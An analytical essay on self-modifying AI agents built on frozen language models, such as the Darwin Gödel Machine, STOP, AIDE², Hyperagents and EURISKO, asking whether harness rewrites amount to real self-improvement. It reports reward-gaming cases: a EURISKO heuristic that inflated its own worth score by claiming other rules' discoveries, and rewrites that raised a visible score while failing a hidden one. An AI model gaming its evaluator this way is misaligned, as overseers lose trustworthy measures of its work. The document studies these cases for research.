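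The Gödel machine is both self-improving and a search, and a rewrite it adopts may even delete the search procedure that found it. Schmidhuber expects most rewrites to keep the proof search and speed up some subroutines, or to change the order of the proofs by changing the probabilities of the programs that write them. So the self-improvement he expects is largely a search changing its own proposals.

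He also describes a version that needs no rewrite. Whenever the machine finds a useful proof, it stores the program that wrote it. On the next problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the stored one and half on fresh ones. The machine finds the answer much sooner if the stored program helps again, and the loss is limited if it doesn't, because half the time still goes to other programs. While solving its problems, the machine is in effect also searching for faster ways to search.

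This example shows that something can be both a search and self-improvement, but it gives little support for calling the DGM self-improvement. The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof that covers all the consequences, including the effect on every later rewrite. The DGM requires no such proof, so a child that fixes Django bugs well but edits agents badly can still become a favoured parent.

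Training a neural network by gradient descent is also a search. It moves through possible weights step by step, in the direction that reduces error, and people readily call this learning.

Natural selection is the strongest counterexample to the claim that generate-and-test cannot change its generator. Mutations arise without foresight and the environment tests them, so the search began about as blind as a search can be. Yet it produced sexual reproduction, which mixes the genes of two parents as copying with errors cannot, and repair enzymes, which influence how many copying errors survive. Both changed how variation arises. Zhang and colleagues take this as their model, writing that evolution tends towards "an ever greater capacity to evolve".

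The comparison with evolution supports less than its proponents want. Biologists disagree about whether selection favoured such mechanisms because they help later evolution, or whether that help is a side effect. Few people would say that a lineage of bacteria improved itself, since nothing in it tries to improve. Evolution does show that a search can start with a generator nobody designed and end with a different one. But this took hundreds of millions of years, so it is not evidence about whether 80 iterations are enough.

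### The carpenter, the chess player and the scientist

A critic can make the objection without the word "search" by arguing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the same worker when it scores 50% as when it scored 20%. On this view, it only has better tools, and better tools don't make a better worker. Human cases are a fair test of that last claim.

Suppose a carpenter gets a better jig, a frame that holds the wood and guides the saw. Her joints become more accurate, but without the jig she cuts as she did before, so it seems that her workshop has improved and she hasn't. A chess player who consults an engine also plays far better, but loses the whole gain without it. But a scientist who learns a new method, such as the randomised trial, seems to become a better scientist. Her brain is no faster and the method came from a textbook, but she keeps it for the next problem and designs experiments she would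 not have thought of before.

These verdicts suggest testing for improvement by removing the tool and checking whether the gain remains. By that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has not improved, because without the new harness the model behaves exactly as it did before.

However, the test gives the wrong answer in a variant of the chess case. Suppose the player learns which positions to hand to the engine, how long to let it run, and when to distrust its first choice. She now gets better moves out of the same engine, though on her own she plays no better than last year. Surely she has become better at playing with an engine, but taking the engine away would hide this. To see her improvement, we have to leave her the engine and compare her results with last year's.

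The DGM is closer to this variant than to the carpenter. The frozen model corresponds to the engine because it supplies most of the ideas. The harness corresponds to the player's habits because it determines when to consult the model, how often, and what to do with conflicting answers. The removal test doesn't help here, since the code can't do anything without the model. The alternative is to keep the model and swap the harness, which gives the 20% and 50% scores on the DGM's own tasks.

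Better use of a tool counts as improvement of the user when the user carries the better way of working from one task to the next and does better with the same tool. The critic is right that the weights have not improved, but the agent has, if it includes the harness. People apply the same standard to themselves, though they rarely notice it. Genewein and colleagues argue that the recent growth in human cognitive ability comes far more from accumulated tools and texts than from genes, because genes change so slowly.

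None of this shows that the DGM's agent has got better at improving agents. A jig for dovetail joints helps a carpenter make better drawers. A truer straightedge does too, but it also helps the carpenter make better jigs, and perhaps an even truer straightedge. A workshop full of dovetail jigs and a workshop with one very good straightedge could make furniture of the same quality this year, and nobody could tell from the furniture which workshop would improve faster.

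### Two per cent and four per cent

A numerical example shows the same difficulty. If 2% of the changes a system proposes are useful, 200 proposals will yield 4 useful changes on average. If 4% are useful, 100 proposals will yield the same average.

| | 200 proposals at 2% | 100 proposals at 4% | 100 proposals at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected useful changes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 98.2% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
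| Proposals per useful change | 50 | 25 | 50 |

If each proposal has a chance $p$ of being useful, the chance of at least one useful change in $n$ proposals is $1-(1-p)^n$. Acharya and colleagues use the same formula as a lower bound on the chance that a round of their search produces an improvement. The first two columns are almost identical, and the spread around the average is the same, about 2 useful changes either way. Somebody who receives only the two finished agents can't tell which system had the better source of proposals. They would also need to see the budgets, which show that one system needed twice as many attempts.

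The budget has to be counted in model calls, though, not proposals. Suppose an improver makes two attempts at each change, much as the later DGM agents do with their tasks, and always recognises a useful one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being useful, the chance per proposal is $1 - 0.98^2$, or 3.96%. The generator is now almost twice as good per proposal but no better per model call, because each proposal contains two draws from the old distribution.

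Chance can also hide a difference between generators. If two generators with success rates of 2% and 4% make 100 proposals each, the better one will have no more successes than the worse one about 27% of the time. A run of 80 iterations, like the DGM's, is too short for the number of successes alone to reveal a difference of this size.

A small difference in one round would matter a lot if it kept growing. Suppose 2% of proposals are useful at first, and every 4 useful changes double that rate. The first 4 take 200 proposals, and the next groups of 4 take 100, 50 and 25, so 16 useful changes take 375 proposals. At a constant 2% they would take 800. The doubling can't continue for long, because five doublings bring the rate to 64% and a sixth would put it above 100%. Once the rate reaches its limit, any further speed-up has to come from proposals that take less time or compute, or from more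 valuable changes.

In real runs the success rate may well fall, because the obvious improvements are found first. An improver that has become better could then succeed only as often late in the run as it did at the start, because the problem has become harder. Early and late success rates within one run are therefore weak evidence of whether the improver got better. A fair experiment has to start the early and late improvers from the same agent and give them the same budget.

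Drawing more proposals did little to make up for a weak proposing model in the experiments of Acharya and colleagues, although the arithmetic suggests that it always can. On SST-5, a benchmark for rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, accuracy after a single round rose from about 45% with the smallest proposing models to about 55% with the largest. Going from 1 proposal to 15 made little difference at any size. The formula assumes that each draw has an independent chance of success, which may not be true of a model that keeps returning to the same few ideas. More draws also don't help if the model has no chance of making a useful proposal.

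A larger model has different weights, so this result doesn't show that a better harness can improve a frozen model as much. When the proposing model stayed the same, a search that kept its best prompts and built on them beat the best single-round result by 3.7 points on SST-5. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the lead was 1.3 points, which is within the noise. The code that ran the search didn't change. Acharya and colleagues leave open the recursive case, in which "the optimized text is the optimizer's own".

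A critic of a self-modifying agent can therefore still argue that its results came from more draws from the same distribution, since enough draws can produce impressive results. To rebut this, the builders have to show that changes the agent made earlier in the run improved the distribution without increasing the resources used per draw. If a researcher swaps in a stronger model halfway through, the draws also improve, but because of the researcher's change rather than the agent's.

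## What the frozen model contributes

The frozen model largely determines which changes a self-modifying agent tries. Suppose a useful edit consists of 40 particular characters. A process that picks each character at random from the 95 printable ones has about one chance in $10^{79}$ of producing it. A language model trained on a lot of similar code may write that edit, or an equivalent one, on its first attempt. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* that many earlier analyses of self-improving programs imagined drawing programs at random or listing them in order, regardless of the goal. With a language model, people can describe the goal in the prompt.

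A model can also make use of a failure. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewriting a pruning method, which shrinks a trained network by removing some of its weights. The original method left the network with a perplexity of 53.4 (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better). The agent's first attempt scored 572. In its notes, the agent traced the error to a step that overwrote the first layer's input, so that the pruning read activations from the last layer instead. The final version reduced perplexity to about 13, partly through distillation, which trains the pruned network to imitate a better one.

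Mutation and selection alone would have discarded the version that scored 572, showing only that it was bad. The agent instead hypothesized a cause, which also suggested the repair. The idea of distillation came from the training data, where people had written about it.

### STOP, an early case

STOP is a 2023 system in which a language model rewrites the short program that calls it. The improver $I$ takes a scoring function $u$, a draft solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new draft:

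$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

The seed improver, which the researchers wrote, asks the model for several better versions of the draft, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also serve as the draft. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set $D$ of practice tasks, and each round applies the current improver to its own code:

$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

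The practice task was learning parity with noise. A hidden subset of ten bits determines whether a string gets the label odd or even, some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the right labels for new strings. While rewriting the improver, the model received only a template with gaps where the task would go, so it couldn't tailor the improver to parity.

GPT-4 proposed beam search (keeping several of the best partial solutions), genetic algorithms and simulated annealing (accepting some worse solutions early on and fewer later). One of the improvers it wrote keeps the three best solutions, switches at random between exploring and refining, and stops after three rounds without progress. Average accuracy on new parity problems rose over one to three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then ran one of the better improvers on five tasks it had not been developed for.

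| Task | Starting draft | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a list of logical conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The table reports an improver that was selected because it was good, so it shows what a successful run can produce, not an average one. Even so, an improver developed only on noisy parity did much better on 3-SAT than the seed it started from, which suggests that some of its improvements in using a language model were general.

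The same procedure made performance worse when GPT-3.5 or Mixtral replaced GPT-4. The seed and the loop were unchanged, so the difference came from the model. An improver damaged by one rewrite has to carry out the next, which may be why errors persisted.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote that because the language model stays unaltered, "this is not full recursive self-improvement". They also pointed out that a program that is better at improving task solutions is not necessarily better at improving itself. The DGM's builders later assumed that it would be.

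Stronger models have since made much larger rewrites practical. STOP changed one short program over a few rounds, whereas the DGM modified a whole coding agent over 80 iterations. But success still depends on the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process while running. This beat pipelines people had designed in advance when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was medium-strength.

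### What AIDE² changed in a research agent

AIDE² shows in more detail what a recent model proposes. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a fixed agent running Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a simpler research agent running Gemini 3 Flash. Their main run accepted seven of 99 proposals. The research agent tries successive versions of a piece of code to improve its score. Initially, it always built on the highest-scoring version so far and included the full history of earlier attempts in every prompt.

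The final agent chooses among five strategies instead, such as a conservative edit, an aggressive rewrite or a robust and simple solution. Most of the time it uses UCB1, a published rule for the "bandit" problem of dividing a limited number of tries among options of unknown value. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the option $j$ with the largest

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_j$ the number of times it has been tried, and $n$ the total number of tries. Suppose that after 60 tries one strategy averages 0.70 over 40 tries and another averages 0.60 over 5. The values are 1.15 and 1.88, so the rule picks the neglected strategy despite its lower average. In 30% of its steps, the final agent picks a strategy at random instead, with better odds for those whose best result is higher.

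Every five steps, the agent also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. If the current approach has stalled, this lets the agent try another without discarding a good solution and starting over.

The final agent also puts a short summary in its prompts instead of the full history, which made them about 7 times smaller on one benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so a fixed budget buys more attempts. The agent adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt, but only when at least 15% of attempts crash.

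One of the additions, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, had no effect. It penalised each candidate for its distance from the median of the top candidates. With a penalty of half that distance, for example, scores of 0.90 and 0.80 around a median of 0.70 become 0.80 and 0.75, so the order stays the same. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed a choice. The idea sounds sensible, and a model trained on a lot of sensible code could easily write it. It stayed in the code because the loop accepts or rejects a rewrite as a whole and doesn't check that each part contributes.

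### Recall or discovery

Little of this would surprise a specialist. UCB1 dates from 2002, and summarising a long history is ordinary practice. Srikanth and colleagues also compare ten representative proposals that the loop rejected with known methods. Nine resemble existing techniques, such as restart policies, majority voting and genetic algorithms with several separate populations. They found no direct counterpart for the tenth, which treats many returns to the same candidate as a sign of overfitting. That proposal scored 0.004 below the agent then in place, a difference within the noise.

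A known method can still lead to a discovery. Doctors had given people aspirin for pain for decades before trials showed that it also helps prevent heart attacks. Likewise, Opus 4.7 could have learned about bandit rules and voting from its training data, but not which of them would help this agent on these tasks with this budget. The loop tried several versions of voting, a reasonable idea, and kept none. The agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that the extra model calls used money that could have paid for more search. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade improved the score visible to the agent and failed only on the hidden one.

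AIDE² mostly recalled its ideas, and the run showed which ones worked here. A critic can accept this and still expect the gains to stop once the run has tried the good methods the model knows. That would follow if the model can't come up with new ones.

STOP offers some evidence that a frozen model can propose techniques that weren't in its training data. The version of GPT-4 it used had training data up to 2021, and Zelikman and colleagues report that the model proposed scaffolding techniques that researchers introduced only later. Beam search and genetic algorithms were already decades old, so the new part was using them to organise calls to a language model. Human engineers get credit for such combinations. But researchers arrived at similar ideas within about two years, so the step can't have been very large.

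### Going beyond the default

AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve the algorithms that train models, a more demanding task than rearranging a harness. It has ten research repositories. Eight contain a working training algorithm, and two contain a method for modifying models that are already trained. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code. The benchmark then runs the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the result with an evaluator the agent cannot access. On the common scale, 0 stands for a model that carries no information about the task, 0.1 for the repository's own algorithm and 1.0 for the best value the metric allows.

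Six models, tested in 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, scored 0.166 on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the existing algorithm. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one".

The scale makes the results look worse than they are. On the pruning task, a score of 1.0 would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of the test text with certainty. No language model can do that, and an agent that cut the perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0 scored only 0.42. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so we don't know how well a researcher would do in the same four hours. It is harder to blame the scale for the 124 attempts that made performance worse, because falling below 0.1 does not depend on where the top of the scale is.

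Some attempts clearly beat the default. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the default reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a model that solved 17% of the boards. Claude Opus 5's submissions produced models that solved 100% at three of its five effort settings. These submissions generated boards, computed the optimal moves and trained the model to imitate them. Imitation learning is an old technique, so as in the aspirin case, a known method turned out to be much better for the job.

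Agents more often left the learning method alone. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only settings such as training length or learning rate, and they averaged 0.126. The 122 that changed the loss, the training signal, the update rule or the data averaged 0.226. Chi and colleagues caution that the stronger models made such changes more often, so the gap does not measure their effect.

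Reasoning effort strongly affected what agents attempted. Between the lowest and highest settings, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, which all ran in the same harness, the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.204. The effort setting does not change the weights, so a single attempt at low effort can miss much of what a frozen model can propose.

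### The ceiling argument

However well a harness draws on a frozen model, the critic expects a limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives this expectation a formal version for a system $(W, C)$ with fixed weights $W$ and changeable code $C$. Let $V$ measure the quality of a result, let $z_0$ be the starting point, and let round $t$ raise the expected quality by $\eta_t > 0$. If nothing the system can reach has a quality above $B$, then

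$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0)$$

Infinitely many positive gains can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at a quality of 0.20 under a ceiling of 0.80 can gain 0.05 at most 12 times. If instead the set of reachable changes keeps growing, and every round adds at least a fixed amount $c > 0$, quality eventually passes any ceiling. The paper calls these two cases the stationarity dichotomy.

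Two assumptions connect it to frozen models. The first is that rewriting $C$ can expand what the system can reach while the weights $W$ stay the same. In the paper's example, an agent writes and keeps a script for running tests in isolation, which lets it verify patches it couldn't check before. The second is that there is a maximum quality $V^*(W)$ that no harness the model could build will exceed. Under these assumptions, progress can flatten out, jump when a new tool arrives, and flatten again, but only different weights or a different architecture could raise the final limit.

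The proof is elementary, as the paper acknowledges, and its conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions. On any score that runs from 0 to 1, gains must eventually shrink, even for a system that retrains its weights every night. A run that levels off on a benchmark is therefore no evidence about frozen models in particular. Unbounded growth is possible only on a measure with no maximum. The argument also gives no way to estimate $V^*(W)$, which could be just above the current result or far beyond anything a run will reach.

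The shrinking gains in the paper's data don't necessarily mean that the frozen model had reached its limit. When Claude Sonnet revised its solutions to 55 coding tasks, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first extra round to 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. But tasks that were already solved could not improve further, and the remaining ones were harder. The paper also looked at 9,395 work sessions by human programmers from before AI tools and found that they too changed less and less code as a session went on, though presumably few of them had reached the limits of their ability.

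*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes an experiment that would help, but does not run it. The experiment would put the same model into four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. It would measure the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts with each harness. If this share stays flat across the four, these harnesses don't extend what the model can solve. The DGM's rise from 20% to 50% does not settle the question, because the first agent might have solved many of the same extra tasks given enough attempts.

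### The shell around a model's samples

Another argument for a limit concerns the text a model is likely to produce. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, consider answers $y$ of $T$ steps, each with probability $P(y)$ under the model. If $H_T$ is the entropy of the answers, which is the average value of $-\log P(y)$, the "shell" is the set

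$$A^{(T)} = \{\,y : |-\log P(y) - H_T| \le \epsilon T\,\}$$

for some small constant $\epsilon$. Under assumptions about how steps depend on one another, the chance that a sampled answer falls outside the shell shrinks exponentially with $T$.

For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, 1,000 tosses will give between 870 and 930 heads in more than 99% of cases. A sequence with 500 heads is possible, but nobody will ever see one. The single most probable sequence, all heads, is also outside the shell, because it is only one among a vast number. So leaving the shell doesn't necessarily mean finding something better, or even something strange.

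Drawing more samples hardly helps, since it takes exponentially many to get one outside the usual range. Xu and colleagues suggest that tree search, which extends promising partial answers step by step, has the same problem. Their argument is weaker for tree search, because the formal statement covers an ordinary sample and tree search selects along the way. If the coin is tossed twice at each step and a tail is kept whenever one appears, the share of tails rises from 10% to 19%. That is well outside the usual range, even though every toss uses the same coin.

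Xu and colleagues propose escaping the shell by recombining answers, for instance by continuing the beginning of one with the end of another. The model might never write that ending after that beginning, so the combined answer can lie outside the shell. This fails for the coin, because the tosses are independent and a spliced sequence looks like any other. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their method, not as a theorem about its success. They formally claim only that the probability of escape is above zero, and they note that an answer outside the shell need not be correct. When the pieces don't fit together mechanically, they prompt the model to combine them, and the result is again an ordinary sample, though from a different prompt.

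The change of prompt matters for self-modifying agents because a shell depends on both the model and the prompt, and every round of the DGM gives the model different code and a different failure log. After many rounds, the codebase is the product of many samples with tests in between, and the model probably wouldn't have written it in a single attempt. The shell argument therefore explains why asking once for a perfect agent works badly, but it doesn't set a limit on what a long series of edits can produce.

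### Does it help that code can express anything?

Builders respond to claims of a ceiling by arguing that a frozen model does not restrict which agents are possible, because the agent writes Python and Python is Turing-complete (it can express any computation that a computer can carry out). In *Dalek*, a design for agents that construct their own successors, Xie (2026) similarly argues that a fixed universal interpreter can already run programs that nobody listed in advance.

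That is true, but it concerns only what is possible, not what is likely. It also holds for both the DGM's first agent and a person typing at random into a Python interpreter, so it can't explain why one finds good agents and the other does not.

The reply does refute a cruder version of the ceiling, which says that an agent can do only what its model could do unaided. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers can write a short program that multiplies them correctly. In AI4AI-Bench, one agent had to find the best way to average 72 trained models. It first built a faster testing setup, which cut the time for scoring one combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. With its weights unchanged, the agent could then test 500 combinations in the time that one had taken. If frozen weights impose a limit, they limit which programs the model can come up with and, with the help of tests,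 identify as good.

### Where the improvement is stored

In Xie's design, the language model is a replaceable part that writes candidate code, and a separate compiler accepts or rejects it. This suggests an experiment on existing agents in which the model is replaced to see whether the improvement remains.

A harness developed with one model often helps other models too. The harness that the DGM developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sakana AI reports a gain with o3-mini. In another run, only Python tasks guided the search, but the resulting agent also improved on Rust, C++ and Go. Srikanth and colleagues compared their first and final research agents on three models, two of which had played no part in the run. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, the final agent scored higher than the first with all three models. Gemini 3 Flash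 in the final harness scored 1,858, ahead of the far more expensive Fable 5 in the starting harness with 1,796, though the lead is just under two standard errors. Part of the difference came from a defect in the starting harness, where 48 runs broke off because the growing prompt no longer fitted the model's context window.

A gain that survives a change of model is stored in the code. This means that the model is not all that matters, and that the harness contains more than tricks for one model's quirks. But it still took a model's knowledge to produce the gain. For example, Opus 4.7 proposed the bandit rule that now works for Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

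The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. For Fable 5, the strongest model tested there, the two harnesses scored within one standard error of each other, possibly because some of the rewrites make up for weaknesses that Fable 5 doesn't have on these tasks. Rewrites of that sort would become less useful as models improve.

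## What it means to rewrite the improvement procedure

When a frozen model rewrites code, that code can include the part that prompts the model for rewrites. When builders say that a system improves its own improver, they may mean that the system can edit the improver, that it did so during a run, or that the edited improver produces better successors than the old one. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

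Article V of the US Constitution, for example, sets out how to amend the Constitution. Many lawyers think an amendment could change Article V itself, which would make the procedure editable, but none of the 27 amendments has done so. If Congress and the states changed it, say by requiring fewer states to ratify, it would take decades to find out whether the new procedure led to better amendments or only to more of them. With software, reading the code shows whether the improver is editable, and comparing two versions shows whether a run edited it, but only an experiment can show whether the edit made it better.

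### Who improves the improver?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Hyperagents* that when a fixed improver keeps editing a task agent, the improver's design limits how good the agent can become. One could add a second improver to edit the first, but the second would then be fixed. This regress problem remains however many levels people add, because the top one never improves.

The self-referential answer is to make the improver part of the program it edits, so that no higher-level program is needed to improve it. STOP did this by giving a short program its own code to improve. Programmers do something similar when they write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) in the language it compiles, because each version can then compile the next. Self-reference alone doesn't guarantee improvement, since a compiler can recompile the same source code forever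 without getting any better.

The limit in the regress argument also applies only to which agents a fixed improver is likely to find and how soon. It doesn't restrict which agents are possible, so a well-designed fixed improver may get quite far.

A self-referential improver modifies itself, but something must still evaluate whether each new version is better. If the improver also made that judgment, there would be no independent check on its changes. The systems below differ mainly in what they use to evaluate changes.

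### The Gödel machine's proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses a proof. It keeps its current software until it has proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{rewrite now}] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $R$ is the total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find if it waited. A rewrite that passes is therefore worth making immediately. A change to the proof searcher has to pass the same test as a change to anything else, and so does a change to the code that would change the proof searcher. One condition covers every level, which is Schmidhuber's answer to the regress.

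But a proof needs axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software and the environment. Nobody can write these axioms for a coding agent, because they would have to specify how a language model responds to a reworded prompt and what kinds of bugs people will report next year. Even the DGM's switch from overwriting whole files to replacing single strings, an obvious improvement, has no such proof.

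Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine may have to pass over some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, this limit matters much less than the missing axioms, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

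### EURISKO's heuristics

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a system that did not use proofs. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting concept. It started with sets and arrived at numbers and primes, but its later discoveries were dull. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written with sets in mind and which were of little use for the newer concepts.

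In EURISKO, the successor to AM, Lenat stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on. A rule for making a useful concept more specific could then do the same to a useful heuristic, including itself. This made the improvement procedure editable, and EURISKO did edit it.

Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981, when it helped Lenat design the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. They won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to the program, since he had regularly gone through its output, rewarding heuristics he liked and deleting bad ones.

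Each heuristic had a worth score, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat eventually found that one new heuristic had risen almost to the top of the scale by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery.

Progress had stalled by the mid-1980s, and people still disagree about why. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that small changes to a program produce meaningful results only if the language suits the subject. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp, a programming language that suits mathematics so well that a slightly altered concept was often meaningful too. But most small changes to heuristics written the same way produced nonsense. Lenat later emphasized the lack of common sense more, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

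Others suspected that Lenat's own judgement accounted for much of EURISKO's success. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had raised similar doubts about AM, whose published descriptions they found hard to reconcile. Lenat did not publish EURISKO's code, so nobody could settle the question by running it without him.

Frozen language models remove some of these obstacles because they can make sensible edits to long programs and encode many everyday facts. But they don't help with the heuristic that got credit for other rules' finds, because that fault was in how the system evaluated its rules.

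### Promptbreeder and the fixed step in the DGM

Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, evolves text instead of code. Each member of its population contains task prompts and a mutation prompt for rewriting them. The algorithm draws two members, scores them on a batch of questions, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. In some alterations, the language model follows the mutation prompt to rewrite a task prompt. In others, it first rewrites the mutation prompt, following a fixed instruction to summarise and improve it, and then applies the new version to a task prompt.

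This is openly a search, and Acharya and colleagues list it among the evolutionary methods for optimising prompts. The mutation prompts have no score of their own. They survive if the task prompts paired with them do well, even though that success may come from an earlier mutation prompt or from luck. The researchers also ran a version with frozen mutation prompts for comparison. Chen and colleagues report that their independent coder judged the budgets to be matched, while an earlier survey treated the comparison only as a test of one operator. Even with matched budgets, it tests whether evolving the mutation prompts helps a run, not whether the later mutation prompts are better than the first.

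The DGM also evaluates its improver indirectly. Its diagnosis step uses a fixed prompt to request a plan for improving the agent's "coding ability". Zhang and colleagues tested the unmodified DGM on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for a robot. Its median test score was zero on both.

They then rewrote the diagnosis prompt by hand, adding the code of a separate task agent and a description of the task. This manual change made the DGM's improver much better, raising the medians to 0.590 and 0.348.

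### Hyperagents: one editable program

*Hyperagents* describes a system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), in which the program can rewrite its own improvement procedure. The program contains both the task agent and the improver, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta agent. DGM-H keeps the DGM's archive and almost the same formula for choosing parents, but drops the separate diagnosis. Instead, the parent's own improver selects what to change in the task agent, in itself or in both.

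The starting program is very simple. The task agent makes one call to a model and returns the answer. The improver has a tool for running shell commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line prompt telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The program also gives the improver the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but the prompt doesn't mention either or state a goal. Zhang and colleagues kept the program this simple to avoid narrowing the search in advance.

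A run can rewrite the prompts, the tools, the memory, the error handling, the code that reads the model's answers, and the number and order of model calls, within a time limit for each iteration. The model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one side experiment.

The tests cover four domains, with five runs of each method:

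- Coding uses Polyglot, as in the DGM experiments.
- In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it.
- In robotics reward design, the agent writes a reward function, which then trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practise on walking forward. In the final test, the robot has to raise its torso as high as possible.
- In mathematics grading, the agent gives a solution to an olympiad-level problem 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. Zhang and colleagues kept this domain back to see whether a better improver helps on something new.

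On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median rose from 0.084 to 0.267, compared with 0.142 to 0.307 for the original DGM with the same models. In coding, the domain the DGM was designed for, making the diagnosis editable therefore gave about the same improvement as the handwritten version.

The main experiment optimised paper review and robotics together for 100 iterations, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet making the edits. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

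| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with a hand-customised diagnosis | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
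| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The intervals come from resampling the runs. With only five runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best, because the worst run is the median of a resample 5.8% of the time and a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. So the worst run of DGM-H beat the best run with a fixed improver by 0.46 on paper review but only 0.007 on robotics.

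### How much of the gain is real

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The first agent scored nothing because its answers were not in the required format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was correct on 49% of them, so an agent can score about 0.5 by giving readable verdicts, regardless of what the papers contain. That leaves about 0.2 of the rise for better judgement. The final score is still above the 0.630 of a human-designed AI reviewer.

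In robotics, the robot's behaviour changed more than the score shows. The obvious reward function, which rewards height, produces a robot that stands still and stretches, scoring 0.348. To do better, the robot has to jump, which means crouching first and briefly losing height. DGM-H almost always found reward functions that made the robot jump, while the hand-customised DGM often got stuck with ones that made it stand.

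The comparison with a fixed improver is weaker evidence than it looks because that improver was so poor. In most of its runs, the selected agent still scored zero on paper review after 100 iterations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could surely fix a formatting problem if someone pointed it out, but the one-line prompt doesn't include an instruction to look at the results. The experiment shows that a run can turn an almost aimless improver into a useful one, but not whether it can make a competent improver better.

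The hand-customised DGM started with a competent diagnosis step. Its medians are lower than DGM-H's in both domains, but the ranges overlap and the differences are not statistically significant. The test has little power, since even five wins out of five would give an exact one-sided p-value of only 0.031. The safest reading is that DGM-H, without human help, built an improver about as good as the one people had written for these tasks.

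Removing the archive, so that each child replaces its parent regardless of quality, also reduced the paper-review median to zero. But one of those runs reached 0.560, so the improver can sometimes make progress without an archive, though not reliably.

### What the improver changed about itself

Zhang and colleagues found the following additions in the improver's code, none of which they had asked for:

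- a function that reads the ten most recent result files and puts a success rate and any error messages into the improver's prompt
- a prompt that tells the improver to look for weaknesses in the code and the test results
- a planning rule that suggests fundamental changes when more than five iterations remain, and only cautious ones when there are two or fewer
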